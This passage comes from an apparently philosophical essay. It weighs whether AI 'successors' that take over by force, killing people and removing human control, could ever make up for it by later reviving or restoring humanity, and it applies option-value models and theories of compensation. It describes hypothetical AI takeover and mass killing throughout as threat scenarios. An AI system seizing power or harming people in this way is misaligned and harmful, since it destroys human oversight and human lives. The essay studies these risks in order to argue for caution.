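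The successors couldn't assume that people who died in the takeover would want to be brought back. The Brain Preservation Foundation notes that even the contracts people sign to donate their brains to science don't address revival, and someone who dies in a takeover has usually signed nothing. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 45% of philosophers said they would choose immortality and 41% said they would not. An ordinary second life is much easier to accept than immortality, but some people would still refuse it, especially from the machines that had killed them. The successors could revive people and offer to let them die again, but that would be a terrible choice to put to someone who had just been revived.

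Being glad to be back doesn't mean the dictionary-maker agreed to what happened. Greenblatt's exception for uploads who would be fine with it on reflection doesn't settle the matter, because she might be fine with being alive again but not with the scan, the killing or the 500 years. A patient can be grateful for the result of an operation that a surgeon forced on her and still have every right to be furious.

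If the dictionary-maker were brought back, she would have to live in an unfamiliar society. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, kept fighting in the Philippine jungle until 1974 because he didn't believe the Second World War had ended. When he went home, his parents were still alive and everyone spoke his language, but he felt so out of place that he left within about a year to raise cattle in Brazil. The dictionary-maker would have been away for five centuries, compared with his three decades, and the people in the habitat would be descendants of children raised by machines.

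Reviving everyone in her valley at once would help a great deal, because her neighbours would speak her grandmother's language and remember the same jokes. They could sing at each other's weddings again, and some of them might want the dictionary. But they would still be without the cousins who had moved to the city, the city itself and the university that was going to publish her book.

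## How far the remaining losses justify treating succession as irreversible

Even if the successors revived everyone in her valley, the dictionary-maker would still have missed the wedding, but a missed wedding can't be recovered without a takeover either. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend this afternoon working. If "irreversible" meant only that, it would not distinguish a takeover from ordinary events such as a game of tennis.

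Permanence alone isn't much of a reason for caution. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but hardly anyone minds for long. Whether people can reverse a loss also often depends on how much they are willing to pay. With enough money, they can regrow many felled forests.

Sunstein therefore settles on two more exact meanings of irreversibility. An irreversible act can destroy *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It can also cause an *irreparable loss*, the loss of something unique that no later good can fully replace. For example, when a species of tiger dies out, people feel they have lost more than a sum of money.

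Concern about options leads to a fairly definite policy of giving something up to stay flexible. For instance, people might take more care before marrying in a country where divorce is difficult. Concern about uniqueness doesn't lead to any particular policy, but Sunstein thinks it should make people more vividly aware of what they stand to lose, so that they don't dismiss it as one more cost.

In a later article, *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2017) discussed "irreparable harm", which plaintiffs in American courts must show to get a preliminary injunction. Some losses are irreparable because nothing would restore the earlier state. Others are irreparable because what people can do isn't enough, or because outsiders can never know whether it is. A takeover could cause all three kinds of loss. Nobody could rebuild the herder who left no records. The children in the habitat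 are not enough for parents whose own children died. If survival depends on having the same soul, no outsider could tell whether the woman who woke up was the dictionary-maker.

Sienicki and Sienicki don't consider a finite interruption of human control enough to make the loss existential, so a takeover that ended after four centuries with a real return of control would not count. But people deciding whether to risk a takeover can't know that it would end. Economists have a theory of choices like this, which must be made before the necessary information is available.

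### Why it can pay to wait

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave the best-known account of why uncertainty should make people slower to do things they can't undo. In its example, the authorities must either preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging, and they don't yet know what each choice is worth.

Suppose logging a forest is worth 60, and leaving it standing will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. If the authorities had to decide today, they should log, because 60 is more than the standing forest's average value of 50. If they can wait a year and find out its value, they will keep the forest if it is worth 100 and log it if it is worth nothing, for an average of 80. Waiting is therefore worth 20 more than logging now, minus any losses from the delay. If they log now, they give up that gain,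 because they can't use the information once the trees are down.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) prove a general version of this in *Option Value*, for a landowner who must develop either all of a site or none of it. They compare an owner who will learn nothing more with one who will learn the truth before a second chance to develop. On average, an owner who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well as one who commits to a plan in advance, so the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for leaving the land alone at first. This holds even for an owner who is not averse to risk and cares only about average benefits.

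Fisher and Hanemann's partly hypothetical example concerns a wild relative of maize that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary maize, it grows back every year, and it is immune to several major viruses. They assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit. In their example, the expected future benefits were about $3.1 billion from developing the land and less than $0.8 billion from preserving it. The option to preserve was still worth $328 million, so the owner should develop at once only if development earned at least $328 million more than preservation in the first period.

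An option can therefore have value and still not be worth keeping. The article *Option value* notes, in general terms, that a positive option value doesn't imply that one should delay.

### A model of waiting for better information

The same reasoning can be applied to AI with a simple two-period model. It is only an illustration, and most of the numbers are invented. Humanity can go ahead now with AI systems that will replace it as the shaper of the future, or it can wait until it knows what they would be like. The model uses these quantities:

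- *H* is the value of a human-led future.
- *B* is the value of a future under bad successors who never restore humanity.
- *p* is the chance that the successors are good.
- *r* is the chance that bad successors later restore humanity.
- *L* is the residual loss after they do.
- *c* is the cost of waiting, including the deaths from ordinary causes that earlier AI might have prevented.

If the successors are good, humanity gets them either way, since it would go ahead after learning that they were good. Waiting then makes no difference except for its cost. If they are bad, a humanity that waited would keep its own future, worth *H*. A humanity that went ahead would get *B* if the successors never restored it and *H* − *L* if they did. The advantage of waiting is therefore

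(1 − *p*)[(1 − *r*)(*H* − *B*) + *rL*] − *c*.

If humanity would otherwise have handed over control, the part before *c* is its option value in Fisher and Hanemann's sense. If it would otherwise have kept control, the option value comes from the chance of discovering that the successors would be good.

Let *k* = *L*/(*H* − *B*), the fraction of the loss that a restoration leaves unrepaired. The benefit of waiting is then 1 − *r*(1 − *k*) times what it would be if restoration were impossible. For example, if a restoration is certain and would repair three-quarters of the loss, a quarter of the benefit remains.

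| *r* | *k* | Share due to the chance of no restoration | Share due to residual losses | Total share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 90% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 10% | 0.09% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10% | 45% | 55% |

Residual losses matter more the likelier bad successors are to restore humanity. If the chance of restoration, *r*, is 10%, raising the residual loss *k* from 0.001 to 0.5 increases the surviving share only from 90% to 95%, because nearly all of the danger is that humans never come back. If *r* is 90%, the same change raises the share from 10% to 55%. Residual losses account for most of the benefit only when *k* is greater than (1 − *r*)/*r*. This is impossible when *r* is 50% or less, but when *r* is 90%, *k* only has to exceed about 0.11.

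Someone who thinks restoration is very unlikely can therefore treat succession as irreversible without deciding whether a copy of the dictionary-maker would be the same person. The philosophical disputes matter most to people who think restoration is likely and take comfort from it.

The value lost through delay can change the decision. Suppose a human-led future is worth 100, a bad successor future is worth nothing, and the successors are as likely to be good as bad. Before subtracting that loss, waiting is worth 45 when *r* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.001, 5 when *r* is 0.9 and *k* is still 0.001, and 27.5 when *r* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.5. If the delay loses 10, humanity should go ahead with succession only in the second case, where waiting is worth 5.

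People must also be able to learn something while they wait. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. This is reasonable for a forest, because botanists can study redwoods without felling the whole stand. With AI, researchers may learn most by building the systems they are worried about. They could test these systems in isolation before giving them any power, much as botanists could fell a single tree to study it. But some bad successors might pass every test, and if a third of them did, the benefit of waiting would fall by a third.

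### How the four views set the size of the loss

On the total view, *k* is about 0.001 if the successors restore everything else after a thousand-year gap, because the life-years calculation for a million-year future gave a loss of about 0.1%. If they restore only a small colony, *k* is almost 1.

On a person-affecting view, *k* is 1 if the successors only make new people, because the dead get nothing back. The chance of restoration then makes no difference. If the successors revived half of the dead and gave them back their lost years, *k* would be about 0.5. Someone with this view need not favour a long wait, because for her *H* − *B* covers only what living people stand to lose, and many of them would die during a delay.

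For someone who cares most about projects and relationships, *k* depends on which ones. She might choose 0.3 if she thinks new humans can rejoin the old scientific team, as Knutzen's account allows, or 0.9 if she cares mainly about her village's songs and the people she sang them with. The table uses 0.6 as a compromise.

For authorship, *k* depends on whether the successors give up their power. A human council that the successors could dissolve at any time might repair a tenth of the loss. Real independence might repair most of it, but humanity would still have lost centuries of choices and would inherit a world that machines had arranged.

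| View | What the successors do | *k* | Share that survives if *r* = 0.1 | Share that survives if *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Restore everything after 1,000 years | 0.001 | 90% | 10% |
| Person-affecting | Make new people only | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Person-affecting | Revive half of the dead | 0.5 | 95% | 55% |
| Projects and relationships | Make new people and give them the archives | 0.6 | 96% | 64% |
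| Authorship | Allow a council they can dissolve | 0.9 | 99% | 91% |
| Authorship | Give humans real independence | 0.3 | 93% | 37% |

The values of *k* for projects and authorship are guesses, and others could reasonably choose differently. Using the same *r* throughout is also unrealistic, because the successors would sacrifice much less by growing babies than by giving up their armies. For authorship, a 90% chance of a powerless council leaves 91% of the benefit of waiting. A 10% chance of real independence leaves 93%, so the better kind of restoration is no more reassuring, because it is so much less likely.

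Someone who is unsure which view is right could average the values of *k*, but the result depends on how she weights them, because the views measure different losses. The total view counts 10¹⁶ life-years over a million years, and the person-affecting view counts about 370 billion. If she added these together, the total view would dominate even if she thought it had only a 1% chance of being right. She could instead weight each view's *k* only by how likely she thinks that view is. An even split between the total view with full restoration and the person-affecting view with new people only would then give a *k* of about 0.5. If bad successors had a 90% chance of doing both, 55% of the benefit of waiting would remain.

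### Who holds the option to restore

Authorities who postpone logging the redwoods can still decide what to do with them next year. After a takeover, humans can no longer make the decision. The successors may still be able to restore humanity, but whether to do so is up to them.

In the letter *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) asks future AIs to spare humanity. Chakrabarti suggests that an AI could wipe out humans and perhaps resurrect them later, but that this would probably take a lot of resources and the resurrected humans would be less inclined to trust it. Sparing them would preserve the AI's chance to discover new reasons for wanting humans around. Chakrabarti also asks any AI determined to wipe out humans anyway to first make sure it can restore the Earth. These may be good reasons for the AI to wait, but they are about keeping the AI's own options open.

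Bad successors are also the least likely to use the option of restoring humans. The essay *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes a similar objection to a different claim, that humanity should survive so that later generations can decide whether its future is worth having. The essay argues that in the worst futures, those in charge would probably lack the ability or the motivation to stop. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect indifferent or malicious agents to make worse decisions than we could make now.

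This affects the choice of *r*. Suppose good and bad successors are equally likely, and that if humans had died out, every good successor would restore them but only one bad successor in five would. Then 60% of all successors would restore humanity, but *r* is only 0.2 because it applies only to bad successors. With *k* at 0.001, 80% of the benefit of waiting survives. Mistakenly setting *r* to 0.6 would reduce that figure to 40%.

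Bad successors might still care slightly about humans, in the way Greenblatt describes. *Reducing the probability that AI takeover involves violent conflict seems leveraged* predicts that a takeover would eliminate much of the future's long-term value even if the successors cared enough to keep people alive.

Concern of this kind might lead the successors to restore some humans, but it probably wouldn't lead them to return the Earth, let alone the stars. On the total view, that makes *k* large even when *r* is high. For the surviving share to fall to 10%, the successors would have to be bad enough that their own future was worth nothing, yet generous enough to hand nearly everything back. This could happen if kinder machines overthrew the first ones after four centuries, or if the first ones changed their minds. But the successors could also become less kind, and they would have had four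 centuries to use up resources that nobody could return.

Waiting has a similar weakness, because the people who hold the option may use it badly. A commenter on the essay about option value observed that the argument works best for keeping one's own options open, and that humanity might choose very differently from her. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people seeking power could use AI to gain and entrench complete control over a country. A later superintelligence might be able to restore the balance of power, but the people who had seized power would control it, so there may be no good way to ask it to do so.

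Humanity could also lose the option while it waited. If some reckless group had a 2% chance each year of going ahead anyway, the chance that humanity could still choose would fall to about half after 35 years. Sunstein notes that people sometimes do better by giving up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A binding ban on superintelligence might protect humanity in this way, but if nobody could ever lift it, humanity would lose the chance of having good successors.

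Humanity could also delay only the parts of a succession that would be hardest to undo. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without widespread approval. People could then use superintelligence on Earth to help decide how to govern space before any probe had gone too far to recall.

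### When good successors take over by force

Good successors have made no difference to the comparison so far, because humanity gets them whether or not it waits. But they might take over by force. On the total view, machines that killed billions of people could count as good successors if they then built a future with enough well-being. If humanity had waited and learned what they were like, it might have arranged a succession that killed nobody.

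If *D* is the loss from these deaths, the advantage of waiting increases by *pD*. On the total view, *D* is tiny. If the whole million-year future is worth 100, the deaths of everyone alive are a loss of about 0.004.

On a person-affecting view, the deaths can be nearly the whole loss. Let 100 stand for all the years that living people have left, and suppose a takeover kills everyone, with no revival. If the successors have a 90% chance of being good, waiting is worth 10 before costs under the original formula. Adding *pD* raises this to 100, because the dead gain nothing from good successors. If half of people died, which is roughly Greenblatt's expectation, waiting would be worth 50, whatever the chance that the successors were good.

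A person-affecting case for waiting can therefore be strong even if the successors are very likely to be good, as long as they might take over by force. It becomes much weaker if people find a way to prevent the killing without delaying AI.

### Losses that do not fit on one scale

The model needs a single number for the residual loss, but there may not be one. Suppose a woman can become a violinist or a judge and finds neither career better. If they were equally good for her, raising the judge's salary by £100 would make that career better. It probably wouldn't, which suggests that the careers are good in ways she can't measure on one scale. Losing a language and gaining a larger population may be hard to compare for the same reason.

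Sunstein insists that this doesn't make unique things infinitely valuable. Parents take some precautions to protect their children but not every possible one, and people will pay only so much to save a beach. We can still make choices about such things without a precise exchange rate.

People who can't agree on an exact *k* may still agree on a range. If *k* is between 0.2 and 0.8, and bad successors have a 10% chance of restoring humanity, between 92% and 98% of the benefit of waiting remains. Such a small difference would rarely change the decision. If the chance is 90%, between 28% and 82% remains, and the model may not be enough to settle the decision.

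The model has another problem, which a wider range would not solve. It counts a later restoration as making up for part of the takeover, as though benefits to the people in the habitat could offset the harm to the people who died. The philosopher Robert Goodin's *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* helps explain why this might be wrong. Goodin is a utilitarian, but he thinks the kind of compensation matters as well as the amount.

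Goodin distinguishes between compensation that gives people new means to the same ends and compensation that offers them different ends. A man who has lost a leg can get an artificial one, which helps him do what he already wanted to do. A woman whose husband has died might get a Mediterranean cruise. Even if she enjoyed it enough to be as happy overall as before, she would be "differently off", because the cruise would not give her back the life she had chosen. Goodin compares this to selling someone's house without asking. The owner can complain even if the price was excellent and he would have accepted it.

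If the successors revived the dictionary-maker with her notes, her children and her neighbours, they would come fairly close to replacing the means she lost, since she could take up many of her old goals again. Reviving her alone and giving her a beautiful garden would offer her other ends. Making only new people would not compensate her at all, because she would receive nothing.

It can be hard to tell which kind of compensation would be enough. In *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, Page and Heyward (2017) discuss Inuit groups who hunt caribou. A 2005 petition presented the hunt as a key part of Inuit life, with its own skills and knowledge, so food from a shop could not replace it, as it could if caribou were only a source of food. Page and Heyward think that losing part of a valued end is normally worse than losing a means to it, because people can often find other means.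 Authorship seems to be like the hunt. Machines can run hospitals for us, but if they make our choices for us, we have not authored the result.

Some losses may be impossible to make up for with either kind of compensation. *The Irreplaceability of Place* argues that this is true for people on small islands who lose their homeland, and that offering them different ends to pursue can make the harm worse. The two babies from the habitat might likewise worsen the harm to a mother whose own children stayed dead.

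A takeover also wrongs people, and later benefits may not put this right. In *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, Hayenhjelm writes that the dominant view is that compensation can't fully repair a moral wrong without punishment or an apology. Hayenhjelm distinguishes compensation that expresses regret from compensation that only restores what someone lost. Successors could bring humans back as an apology, or because they found humans interesting. But the people they had killed couldn't hear an apology unless they were revived, and it isn't obvious that the children could accept it on the victims' behalf.

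### Planning to compensate for a loss

Goodin concludes that if something is irreplaceable, preventing its loss is better than compensating for it. He borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser about a woman who would pay $5,000 to cut her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%. This suggests she values a healthy breast at $100,000. But she wouldn't necessarily buy $100,000 of insurance, because the money could not restore the breast. She might reasonably insure only the cost of the operation. People who regard restoration as insurance against a takeover should similarly ask which losses it would cover.

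Goodin also separates what we owe people after a loss from what we may count on beforehand. A government should pay the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper, but using the size of that payment to decide whether to buy soldiers flak jackets is a different matter. Similarly, successors who had wiped out humanity might still do something good by creating the ten thousand children and looking after them well. It doesn't follow that people building AI today may take a bigger risk because successors might later build a habitat.

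### The objection that this would forbid too much

A rule against ever imposing a loss that can't be fully compensated would forbid almost everything people do. Every motorway will eventually kill someone who can't be replaced, and so will most medicines if enough people take them. Governments allow both, and most of us think they are right to.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, since people who die during a pause in AI development are as irreplaceable as those who die in a takeover. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) warns that irreversible harms sometimes lie on all sides of a problem and that regulation can cause them. Antibiotics, which Sunstein (2010) discusses in *Irreversibility*, are an example. A doctor who withholds a drug to slow the spread of resistance may lose a patient it would have saved, but prescribing it too freely may help make it useless for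 others.

American courts have faced a version of this difficulty. Some appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and that judges should normally order it stopped. They made an exception when the order itself would irreparably harm the environment, for instance by closing a logging road that crews needed to remove diseased trees before the infection spread. In the 1980s the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides. It added that money can seldom make up for environmental damage, so when such damage is likely, the balance will usually favour stopping it.

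Goodin accepts that a policy can be legitimate even if nobody can fully compensate its victims, so long as something other than compensation justifies it, so his claim is narrower than the objection suggests. People may also choose to give up irreplaceable things, as artists do when they sell their paintings. A government can defend a motorway to the people who will drive on it by pointing out that they all benefit and share the risk, but it can't defend an unnecessarily dangerous bend by promising generous payments to the families of those who die there.

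People could therefore accept Goodin's argument and still build advanced AI. They might defend the risk by pointing to the diseases AI would cure, or to the consent of those put in danger, if they had asked for it. But they could not appeal to the hope that the successors would later make up for a disaster, at least for irreplaceable losses that the victims had not agreed to risk. In the model, this means setting *r* to zero for those losses, which leaves the full benefit of waiting in place, although large enough drawbacks to waiting could still outweigh it.

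Restoration still has some value in planning. If two ways of building AI were equally dangerous, people would have good reason to choose the one that left the successors better able to revive the dead and more likely to want to. But a better archive wouldn't justify choosing a more dangerous design.
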